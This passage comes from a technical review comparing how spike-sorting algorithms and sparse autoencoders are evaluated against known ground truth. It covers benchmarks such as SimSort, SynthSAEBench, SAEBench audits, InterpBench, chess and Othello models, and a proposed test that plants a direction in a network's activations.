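Whether the sorters isolated a neuron depended on its firing rate, the spatial extent of its spikes, its layer and whether it excited or inhibited other cells. These biases cut how well the sorted activity could be used to tell stimuli apart by nearly half, though the low number of isolated neurons was not itself a problem for this task. As with lost coincidences, the damage depends on what the researcher wants to measure, and it would not show up in the number of isolated neurons or their average accuracy.

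The model's realism is open to the same objection that Pachitariu and colleagues raised against Buccino and colleagues' simulation. Garcia and colleagues point out that nearly all detailed cell models come from experiments on tissue outside the living brain, and that these conditions may change the shape of the spikes. If the modelled spikes are harder to sort than real ones, 10% is too low. However, a simulation in which neurons fire independently can't show how sorting errors affect the responses of a connected network.

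### Training a sorter on simulations

If detailed cell models were badly unrealistic, a sorter that learned only from them should fail on recorded spikes. *SimSort* provides a partial test. Its developers took 206 models of rat cortical neurons and simulated 8,192 recordings, each with five neurons around a tetrode. One neural network learned to detect spikes in these recordings. A second learned to convert each spike waveform $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, by minimising

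$$\max\!\left(0,\; \lVert f(x) - f(x^+)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(x) - f(x^-)\rVert^2 + \alpha\right),$$

where $x^+$ is another spike from the same neuron and $x^-$ is a spike from a different one. The penalty disappears once the spike from the other neuron is further away by at least the margin $\alpha$. An ordinary clustering method then groups the converted spikes.

The developers did not adjust the networks to the test recordings. The table compares SimSort's average accuracy with that of the best rival in each test.

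| Test recordings | SimSort | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated neurons from a cortical layer left out of training | 0.85 | 0.84 (MountainSort4) |
| Hybrid, no drift | 0.62 | 0.60 (Kilosort) |
| Hybrid, with drift | 0.56 | 0.54 (IronClust) |
| Recorded waveforms mixed with noise, easier set | 0.75 | 0.73 (MountainSort4) |
| Recorded waveforms mixed with noise, harder set | 0.71 | 0.48 (MountainSort4) |

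Simulated spikes were evidently realistic enough to train SimSort to compete with established sorters on recorded waveforms. The claim that SimSort significantly outperforms them is harder to support. Four of the five margins are 0.01 or 0.02, smaller than the uncertainty in the averages. The one large margin comes from eight recordings with three known neurons each, which the developers converted from a single channel to imitate a tetrode. They also write that SimSort had the best recall on the drifting hybrid recordings, but in their results IronClust's recall was 0.71 and SimSort's was 0.63.

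None of these comparisons included Kilosort4 or used paired recordings. The waveforms in the last four tests came from real neurons, but the experimenters had inserted them into the recordings. SimSort has therefore passed a test of recognising real spike shapes, but its accuracy on neurons that fire and change naturally in living tissue has not been measured.

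## Sparse autoencoders scored on synthetic features

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder much as they test a sorter on a simulated recording. They choose a set of features, generate activation vectors from them, train the autoencoder on the vectors alone, and compare its latents with the chosen features. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did this in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI company.

Their toy data had twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were active more often than others, and some tended to be active together. The autoencoder had an L1 penalty, which rises with the total activation of the latents. To measure recovery, the team found the latent most similar to each feature and averaged the similarities:

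$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(d_i, w_j),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and $N$ is the number of features.

The autoencoder recovered nearly all the features, even with up to eight times as many latents as features, which slightly surprised the team. The penalty had to lie within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. If it was too low, the autoencoder could reconstruct the data well but recover the features poorly. On a small language model, the results differed enough from those on the toy data that the team called for more experiments.

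### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

Many later studies built their own toy models, which made their results hard to compare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created SynthSAEBench as a large common standard, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

To generate an activation vector, the program first decides which features are active. It draws a number $g_i$ for each feature from a normal distribution, with weak correlations between features, and activates feature $i$ if

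$$g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the feature's intended frequency, and $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the threshold that a normal variable exceeds with that probability. The frequencies range from 0.4 for the most common features to 0.0005 for the rarest.

The program then arranges 10,880 of the features into a hierarchy of 128 trees, each with 1 feature at the top, 4 below it, 16 below those and 64 at the bottom. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at a time. For example, "golden retriever" would require "dog", and "dog" would rule out "bird".

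Each active feature gets a strength, usually around 4 or 5, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by these strengths. On average, 34 features are active at once.

So many directions can't all be at right angles to each other in 768 dimensions. For a typical feature, the most similar other feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15, so an active feature also produces a small signal along the directions of inactive ones. This interference can hide weak features, much as distant neurons can hide small spikes in a recording.

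The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a language model to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. Ideally, these latents would represent the 4,096 most frequent features, of which about 25 are active at a time.

### How it matches latents to features

One score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), compares the directions of latents and features. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each latent with a different feature, and the MCC is the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs.

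Another score, F1, compares activity. It pairs each latent with the feature whose direction is most similar and treats the latent as a detector for that feature. If the feature is active on $N$ inputs, the latent on $M$, and both together on $n$, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2n}{N+M}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is higher than SpikeForest's accuracy unless both scores are 0 or both are 1. A latent with an F1 of 0.88 has an accuracy of 0.88/(2 − 0.88), or 0.79.

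SpikeForest scores each ground-truth unit, whereas the F1 average is taken over latents. A latent that matches no feature well therefore lowers the average, but a feature without a latent doesn't. At least 12,288 of the 16,384 features must lack a latent of their own. Several latents can also match the same feature, so the benchmark reports uniqueness, the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents.

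### Scores for five architectures

The five architectures that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested differ mainly in how they choose active latents. The standard design uses an L1 penalty. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, which fixes the average number of active latents per input. Matryoshka autoencoders also use BatchTopK, but must reconstruct the input from the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents as well as from all of them, which encourages the early latents to represent general features.

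Matching Pursuit chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution from the activation vector before choosing the next, much as template matching does with spikes.

The table gives Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results with an average of 25 active latents.

| Architecture | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.779 |
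| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.989 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.984 | 0.792 |
| Standard L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.898 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.835 |

Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction and the worst F1. Matryoshka had the best F1 and MCC but explained the second-least variance, ahead of only the standard design. Reconstruction was also a poor guide to the right number of active latents. When that number fell from 25 to 20, BatchTopK's F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.82, but the variance it explained hardly changed.

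The number of active latents also determines the balance between precision and recall. Suppose each latent tracks one of the 4,096 most frequent features. If the autoencoder activates 45 latents when only 25 of those features are active, overall precision can't exceed 25/45, or 0.56. If it activates 15, overall recall can't exceed 15/25, or 0.60. With a real network, nobody knows how many features are active, so a researcher can't tell whether a given setting causes more false positives or more misses.

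No architecture reached an F1 of 0.9 at any setting. To test whether the data contained enough information to do better, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a supervised classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. These classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.974. As with the best ellipsoid error rate for tetrodes, the comparison shows that the unsupervised method did not use all the available information. Part of the gap may come from thresholds, since each classifier had its own tuned threshold, whereas a latent counted as active whenever it was above zero.

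### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the amount of interference by placing the same number of features in 256 to 1,536 dimensions. In fewer dimensions, where the features overlap more, Matching Pursuit explained more variance but its MCC and F1 fell, while the other architectures explained less variance. They conclude that Matching Pursuit uses the overlap to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

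The geometry of random directions suggests how this works. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given vector typically accounts for about 2% of its squared length by chance. In 256 dimensions, it accounts for more than 5%. Matching Pursuit searches again after every subtraction, so it gets a new chance match at each step. The other designs choose all their latents in one pass, so they can't adapt the choice to what remains.

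This risk is smaller for a spike sorter such as SpyKING CIRCUS, because it builds its templates before matching begins and limits how far each one can be scaled. A Matching Pursuit autoencoder learns its directions through the matching and does not limit how far they can be scaled.

### Few features recovered, much variance explained

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a simpler test with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. They matched each autoencoder to these counts, giving it 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. Researchers can't do this for a real network because they don't know the true counts.

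When all the features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, which activates the same number of latents on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to this stricter limit on active latents.

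They then made the frequencies very unequal, which they consider more realistic. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

The skewed feature frequencies partly explain this second result. They ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 316,000, and under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations. An autoencoder that recovered only those features would explain roughly half the variance. The equal-frequency result is stronger evidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply recovery, because the autoencoders in that test reconstructed most of the data with almost entirely wrong directions.

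### Random baselines on real models

Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether autoencoders with partly random components could pass the usual tests on real models. They used activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, open language models from Google and Meta, and compared full training with three baselines:

- A Frozen Decoder keeps random latent directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to activate them.
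- A Soft-Frozen Decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A Frozen Encoder responds to random patterns in the input, while the thresholds and decoder learn.

The table shows results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma, with 160 of 73,728 latents active. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to detect a concept, such as a profession, from one or a few latents. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

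| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match full training. The baseline scores they cite are 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 on both for full training, but those two scores come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines does well on every metric. Across both models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The gaps in probing and causal editing are still small, though many researchers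 treat these tests as evidence of meaningful features.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. If a latent starts in direction $r$, at right angles to a feature $f$, it can move to $0.8r + 0.6f$. Its cosine similarity with the feature is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but it can still learn a great deal about one. The causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 when they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, and it was about 0.56 with fully frozen directions, so what the decoder learned seems to matter for editing.

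The Frozen Encoder gives clearer evidence against probing. A single latent with a random activation pattern scored 0.638, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.721 after full training. Among tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept. Interpretability scores have a similar problem. A language model described each latent, and a second model used the description to predict where the latent would be active. About 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7. The Soft-Frozen version of BatchTopK averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training.

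The frozen versions of TopK were also competitive on these tests. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's excellent recovery was an artefact of the toy data. But by their own argument, the tests can't be used to tell whether an autoencoder has found real features, so the tests can't show that TopK failed to find them.

### An audit of the tests themselves

Magland and colleagues checked internal metrics for spike sorting against known accuracy. Chanin (2026) did much the same for sparse autoencoders in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, auditing six quality metrics from SAEBench, the standard suite of autoencoder tests on language models.

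He first ran each metric five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. Most scores varied by around 1% or less, but Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) varied by 39% at its usual setting. TPP trains classifiers for several professions, switches off the latents that matter most to one of them, and measures how much more that classifier's accuracy drops than the others'. Its average score was 0.025, and two autoencoders' scores would need to differ by about 0.04 for a single run of each to separate them reliably.

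Chanin then tracked the metrics during training. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two attributes, such as profession and gender, and measures how much switching off the gender latents corrects it. With 500 latents switched off, TPP and SCR scores both fell as training progressed, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse.

In a second set of runs, he compared four similar Matryoshka designs, each trained from three seeds. Only 7 of 34 measurements could distinguish differences between the designs from chance variation, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different design scored best with each seed.

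The third test used 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench. Chanin built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, and calculated the correlation between each one's ranking of the autoencoders and their ranking by true MCC and F1, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The results below are for features that the autoencoders had room to represent.

| Metric | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
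|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1. Sparse probing meets this lenient standard, but its single-feature version is a poor indicator of which latents are active at the right times. Nearly every trained autoencoder also scored above 0.99 on the single-feature version, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

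When Chanin scored a perfect autoencoder, whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most frequent features, it ranked below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders on SCR, even though SCR's usual setting does reasonably well in the table. This may be because a perfect autoencoder needs only one latent for a single feature, so switching off ten also removes unrelated information. That could also explain why the correlation turns negative when SCR switches off hundreds of latents.

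Chanin recommends avoiding TPP and SCR. Interpretability and causal editing can't be tested on synthetic data, because they need real text or a real language model. He instead tested them on a standard Gemma autoencoder after shuffling its decoder directions, so that each latent had the wrong one. Shuffling didn't change the scores for interpretability or either version of sparse probing, because these metrics use only the encoder. Causal editing fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR from 0.21 to zero. An autoencoder with useless decoder directions can therefore pass the more reliable metrics, while SCR, which Chanin advises against, detects the fault.

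### Whether the same latents return

Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start is another check that needs no ground truth. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a close counterpart in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

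In their synthetic model, a latent can be unstable without being noise. If a true feature occupies a plane rather than a single direction, many pairs of directions can describe that plane equally well, so each run may recover the same plane with a different pair of latents.

Similarity between runs also needs to be compared with chance. With 32,768 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a given latent would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so even poorly trained latents may resemble each other more than that. As with sorters, a high score can't rule out an error that every run repeats.

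### Sorting errors and their counterparts

Sorters and autoencoders make similar errors. One autoencoder error, absorption, can occur when one feature is always active whenever another is, as "dog" is whenever "golden retriever" is. The autoencoder can use a latent for each feature, or it can give the retriever latent a direction that combines both, leaving the dog latent to respond to every dog except golden retrievers. The second solution reconstructs the input almost as well with one fewer active latent, so a limit on active latents favours it.

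| Sorting error | Autoencoder error | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Feature splitting: several latents share one feature's activity | Joining the units restores the neuron. Latents for different dog breeds may be real features in their own right, so the "split" depends on how specific a feature should be. |
| Merge | Mixed latent: one direction combines several features | Refractory violations can reveal a merge, but features have no refractory period. An autoencoder with too few latents can also improve its reconstruction by mixing features that occur together. |
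| Missed spikes | Absorption: a general latent stays silent when a more specific one is active | Sorters mainly miss spikes that are small or overlap with others. Absorption follows meaning, and the missing information is still present in another latent. |
| Spurious unit | Latent that matches no feature | In a real network, a latent without an obvious meaning may represent a feature that nobody has recognised. On synthetic data, every latent has a nearest feature, so someone must decide how close is close enough. |

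Absorption is in some ways closer to a failure with overlapping spikes. A sorter would make much the same mistake if it created a third unit for the combined waveform of two neurons and removed those spikes from the units of both neurons.

### Could synthetic data be harder than real activations?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. Autoencoders assume that activations are sums of a few feature directions, and the benchmark makes this true by construction. An architecture that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model, but success there doesn't guarantee success on a language model, because real features may not take this form. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that more realistic data would only make their toy test harder.

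This holds only if the synthetic data are easier in every respect that matters, and interference is one respect in which they may not be. If $k$ features of equal strength $c$ are active in random directions in $D$ dimensions, the interference along the direction of any other feature has a typical size of

$$c\sqrt{k/D}.$$

The table compares the two synthetic datasets with a layer of Gemma-2-2B. The Gemma row is based on an assumed one billion features, the number Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use for comparison, with 125 of them active at once, about the number of active latents in a standard Gemma autoencoder.

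| Data | Dimensions | Features | Active at once | Cosine with most similar feature | Interference relative to feature strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues' toy data | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, assumed values | 2,304 | 1 billion | 125 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

On these assumptions, SynthSAEBench has about as much interference as Gemma, and the toy data have twice as much. Korznikov and colleagues copied the ratio of latents to dimensions from real autoencoders, but the same ratio creates far more overlap in 100 dimensions than in 2,304. The comparison depends on how many features are actually active in Gemma. If 500 were active, its interference would match that of the toy data.

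SynthSAEBench's hierarchy may also make it unusually difficult. Two thirds of its features belong to trees, and a child's strength follows its parent's, so a single combined direction fits both features well, which further encourages absorption. Its directions are also nearly random, whereas a trained network might give well-separated directions to features that often occur together. In other ways the data are easier, because every feature is a straight direction and the features account for all of the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know the right settings for a real model.

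The case against a method is strongest when another method succeeds on the same data. TopK's 99.9% recovery shows that the equal-frequency toy problem was solvable despite the interference, so the data don't explain the other three architectures' failures. The supervised classifiers provide weaker evidence of this kind for SynthSAEBench, because they had the correct answers during training. The failures in both cases expose real weaknesses, but these may matter less in a network with less interference or a looser hierarchy.

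Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that their results carry over to language models, because SynthSAEBench reproduces known patterns such as Matryoshka's good scores on SAEBench despite its poor reconstruction. But Chanin's later audit used SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench's metrics and found two of them, TPP and SCR, unreliable, so the two benchmarks don't provide fully independent support for each other. The Matryoshka pattern is more convincing when it is based on sparse probing, which did better in the audit than those two metrics.

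## Where known answers can come from in trained networks

SynthSAEBench is the counterpart of a simulated recording. A counterpart of the paired or hybrid recording would need real activations from a trained network and at least one component known independently of the autoencoder. Researchers have looked for such components in tasks whose variables they control and in networks they built or trained for the purpose.

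### Supervised dictionaries for a known task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the correct next word is "Mary". Three variables describe such a prompt: the recipient's name, the repeated name and which of the two comes first. Other researchers had already traced how 26 of the model's attention heads (components that move information between words) solve the task and found that these variables mattered.

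To find the direction for a value such as "the recipient is Mary", Makelov and colleagues average a head's activation $a$ over all prompts with that recipient and subtract the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{recipient = Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{recipient = Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

The other two variables change independently of the recipient, so their effects cancel. The activation on a prompt $p$ should then be roughly

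$$a(p) \approx \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{recipient}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}},$$

with each direction chosen to match the prompt. If a variable leaves no linear trace in the activations, its directions shrink to zero as the number of prompts grows, so the method can't invent a feature. It can still find a direction that the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues therefore tested the dictionary by intervening on the model, and then ran similar tests on sparse autoencoders. To test approximation, they replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. They also removed the reconstruction, leaving only the average and the residual, to see whether the preference disappeared. To test control, they subtracted the direction for one name and added the direction for another. They counted the edit as successful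 if the model then predicted the same word as it did when given the real activation from a prompt with the new name. To test interpretability, they compared each latent's activity with the variables using the F1 score, which is 1 for the supervised directions by definition.

Standard autoencoders with an L1 penalty did well on approximation when trained on the task's own prompts, but not when trained on general web text. Even the task-trained ones were much worse at control than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs, TopK and gated autoencoders, came close to the supervised dictionary at control when Makelov and colleagues allowed edits that removed one latent and added one. Many latents also had a clear interpretation, with an F1 above 0.8.

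An edit can succeed for the wrong reason. If an autoencoder had about 100,000 latents, one for every combination of names and order, an edit could change the recipient by overwriting the whole activation. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

The good results for TopK came under favourable conditions. The autoencoder was trained only on prompts from this task, and the team set the number of active latents to three, the number of variables in the task. In a smaller experiment with a model trained on children's stories, the TopK autoencoders were trained on the model's general training data. Changing as many as eight of their latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised directions.

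The supervised dictionary serves much the same purpose as the ellipsoid classifier in the tetrode experiments, since both use answers that the unsupervised method lacks. But the tetrode answers came from a pipette inside a neuron, while the dictionary's variables were chosen by the researchers. Makelov and colleagues call that choice crucial because not every set of variables approximates the activations well.

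### Networks that follow a known program

Researchers can avoid choosing variables after the fact by making a network whose algorithm they know. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Researchers then know the network's circuit, meaning the components that carry out a computation and the connections between them, and can check whether a method finds it. But most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and its features don't overlap, so it can't test whether sparse autoencoders separate overlapping features as they are supposed to.

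Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more natural networks to follow such programs. During training, they ran the network on one input but gave one component the activation it would have had on another. If that component is supposed to hold a variable of the program, this swap should change the network's output exactly as changing the variable changes the program's output. An earlier version of this training let components outside the intended circuit influence the output. Gupta and colleagues penalized this influence and produced 86 small transformers with known circuits.

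On 16 of them, they compared methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, partly on circuits that people had traced by hand, had not shown which method was better. However, the 16 networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because of their strict training, and this may have put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. As with hybrid recordings, the way experimenters build a test can favour one kind of method.

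InterpBench shows which components take part in a computation, but not which directions represent its features. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on it, because each network performs a single task and has too few features for a meaningful result.

### Networks that play board games

Board games offer more variables. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used networks that had learned chess or Othello purely from lists of moves. The moves determine the position, so the researchers knew which piece stood on every square. That gave them 768 yes-or-no properties for chess (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and 128 for Othello.

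They scored autoencoders in two ways. For coverage, they took the F1 score of the latent that best detects each property and averaged these scores over the properties. For board reconstruction, they first used 1,000 games to find latents that detect some property with a precision of at least 0.95. They then predicted the board in 1,000 other games, marking a property as present whenever any of its detectors was active. The table gives the best scores, along with those of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the correct answers.

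| Score | Autoencoder on a network with random weights | Autoencoder on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders learned something about the board, and the probes show how much more they could have recovered. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many latents are narrow. If ten latents each detect a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, with no false positives, each has an F1 of only 0.18, but together they detect all of those positions.

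Coverage was also higher for autoencoders with 8,192 latents than for those with 4,096, a difference that the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity did not show. Karvonen and colleagues see this as an advantage of their metric, but part of the difference may come from the scoring. Coverage uses only the best latent for each property, so extra latents can never lower it, just as extra units can never lower a sorter's accuracy on SpikeForest.

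A researcher who knows the exact board position can still be wrong about how the network represents it. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable latents usually represent pieces by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, not by colour. If a test included both players' turns, a latent for "my knight is on f3" would miss about half the positions with a white knight there. The team avoided this by using only activations from just before white's moves, when the two descriptions agree. With properties less familiar than the colour of a piece, researchers might not notice the mismatch and would give a correct latent a bad score.

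### A language model with known parts

More recently, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) applied the idea to ordinary text in *Sparse Transformer*, training a five-layer language model on simple children's stories as a testbed. Each layer contains a block of 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active can contribute to the block's output. That output is therefore a sum of at most eight vectors from a list that can be read directly from the weights.

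The neurons also seem to have meanings. A language model's descriptions of 100 neurons predicted their activity with an accuracy of 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. The accuracy was 0.605 for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

Korznikov and colleagues trained two kinds of dictionary on the middle layer, each with the correct number of latents and the correct limit of eight active ones. The sparse autoencoder was trained to reconstruct the block's output, and the transcoder to predict that output from the block's input. The autoencoder's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest latent was 0.465. The transcoder had an error of 0.010 and a similarity of 0.709. It still did better when the team changed the number of active latents or used other architectures.

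With 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions, the best match for a given vector would have an average similarity of about 0.24 by chance. The autoencoder reconstructed the output well, but its similarity of 0.465, though above chance, is still far from recovery.

The comparison favors the transcoder, because the block it is trained to imitate has almost exactly the same form as the transcoder. The block's own weights would be a perfect solution. The autoencoder receives only the sum and has to infer which eight vectors produced it. Its failure to find the vectors still counts against it, but the transcoder's advantage could be smaller in a network that wasn't built this way.

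### Planting a known direction

The closest match to a hybrid recording would be a test in which researchers add a known direction to a real network's activations, train a sparse autoencoder on the result and check whether it finds the direction. A short search turned up no published test of this kind, so the design below is a proposal. Several experiments already contain parts of it.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for example, added directions for 500 concepts to a running language model to test its introspection. The researchers computed each direction by taking the model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about" and the concept's name, then subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words. They did not test whether a dictionary could recover these directions.

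Steering vectors are known directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) reports that passing one directly through a trained autoencoder can give misleading results. One likely reason is that a steering vector is a difference between activations, so it may contain a negative amount of some feature, while an autoencoder can only add positive amounts. A fair test would therefore add the known direction to whole activations before training the autoencoder.

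Training new facts into a model is a less direct approach. One experiment in *Believe It or Not* (2025) used a Llama model that had learned 20 false facts and 20 true ones this way. The researchers knew which facts they had implanted, but training determined how the model represented them, so there was no known direction to compare with a latent.

The nearest published experiment removes a feature instead of adding one. Makelov and colleagues found that the activation of one attention head in GPT-2 carried both the recipient's name and the repeated name, and that the model used both. At the best setting, autoencoders had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the recipients' names but only 10% of the repeated names. The directions for the recipient were slightly larger. When the team subtracted a growing fraction of them from the activations, the autoencoders found more and more of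 the repeated names. The autoencoders had therefore missed names that were present in the activations, because they captured the stronger feature at the expense of the weaker one.

A planting test could add a feature as follows:

$$\tilde a(x) = a(x) + z(x)\,c\,d.$$

Here $a(x)$ is the real activation on input $x$, $d$ is the planted direction, scaled to length 1, and $c$ is its strength. The researcher chooses the inputs where $z(x)$ is 1 and sets it to 0 on the rest. After training an autoencoder on $\tilde a$, the researcher finds the latent closest to $d$ and compares its activity with $z$ to compute precision and recall, as for a sorter.

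An autoencoder with too few latents could reasonably miss the feature, because it should use its latents where they reduce the error most. If the feature is active with strength $c$ on a fraction $p$ of inputs, leaving it out raises the average squared error by at most about $pc^2$. By that measure, a feature present on 1 input in 100 with strength 1 matters as much as one present on 1 in 10,000 with strength 10. The researcher would need to vary both frequency and strength to distinguish a shortage of latents from a failure to find the direction, much as spike sorting benchmarks report accuracy at different signal-to-noise ratios.

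Random directions in a large network are almost at right angles to each other, so they may be too easy to separate. The pairwise cosine similarities of the 500 concept directions in the introspection experiments had a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with an expected value of about 0.014 for random directions in the same 5,376 dimensions.

The choice of inputs also matters, because a feature planted on random inputs has no natural relationship to other features. Researchers could borrow SHYBRID's solution by taking a latent from an existing autoencoder, subtracting its contribution, and adding it back at the same strengths along a new direction. Or they could plant a general feature and a specific one that is active on only some of the same inputs. If the general feature's latent were then inactive wherever the specific feature was active, that would be a case of absorption in real activations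 where the right answer is known.

Such a test would share the limits of hybrid recordings. It couldn't identify spurious latents, because nobody knows the rest of the features. It also assumes that features add together. The locust experiments checked this assumption for spikes, but nobody can yet check it for features.

### Whether features exist apart from the method

A paired recording can prove a sorter wrong because the neuron exists independently of the sorter and a pipette can record its spikes separately. If the sorter's output disagrees with the pipette recording, and the pipette is working properly, the sorter has made an error. To reach the same conclusion about an autoencoder, a researcher would have to know that the network has definite features and be able to measure them without the autoencoder.

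In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit consists of smaller ones). They compared autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in another with 768. Adding such latents to the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstruction, so its set of units was incomplete.

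To test whether latents are atomic, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from a large autoencoder. It described each latent as a sum of about four simpler directions. A latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, combined directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

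Sparsity penalties encourage such combinations in autoencoders. Suppose each input shows a circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue. Six latents, three for colour and three for shape, can describe every input with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each coloured shape, need only one active at a time, so training a large autoencoder with a sparsity penalty will favour the nine.

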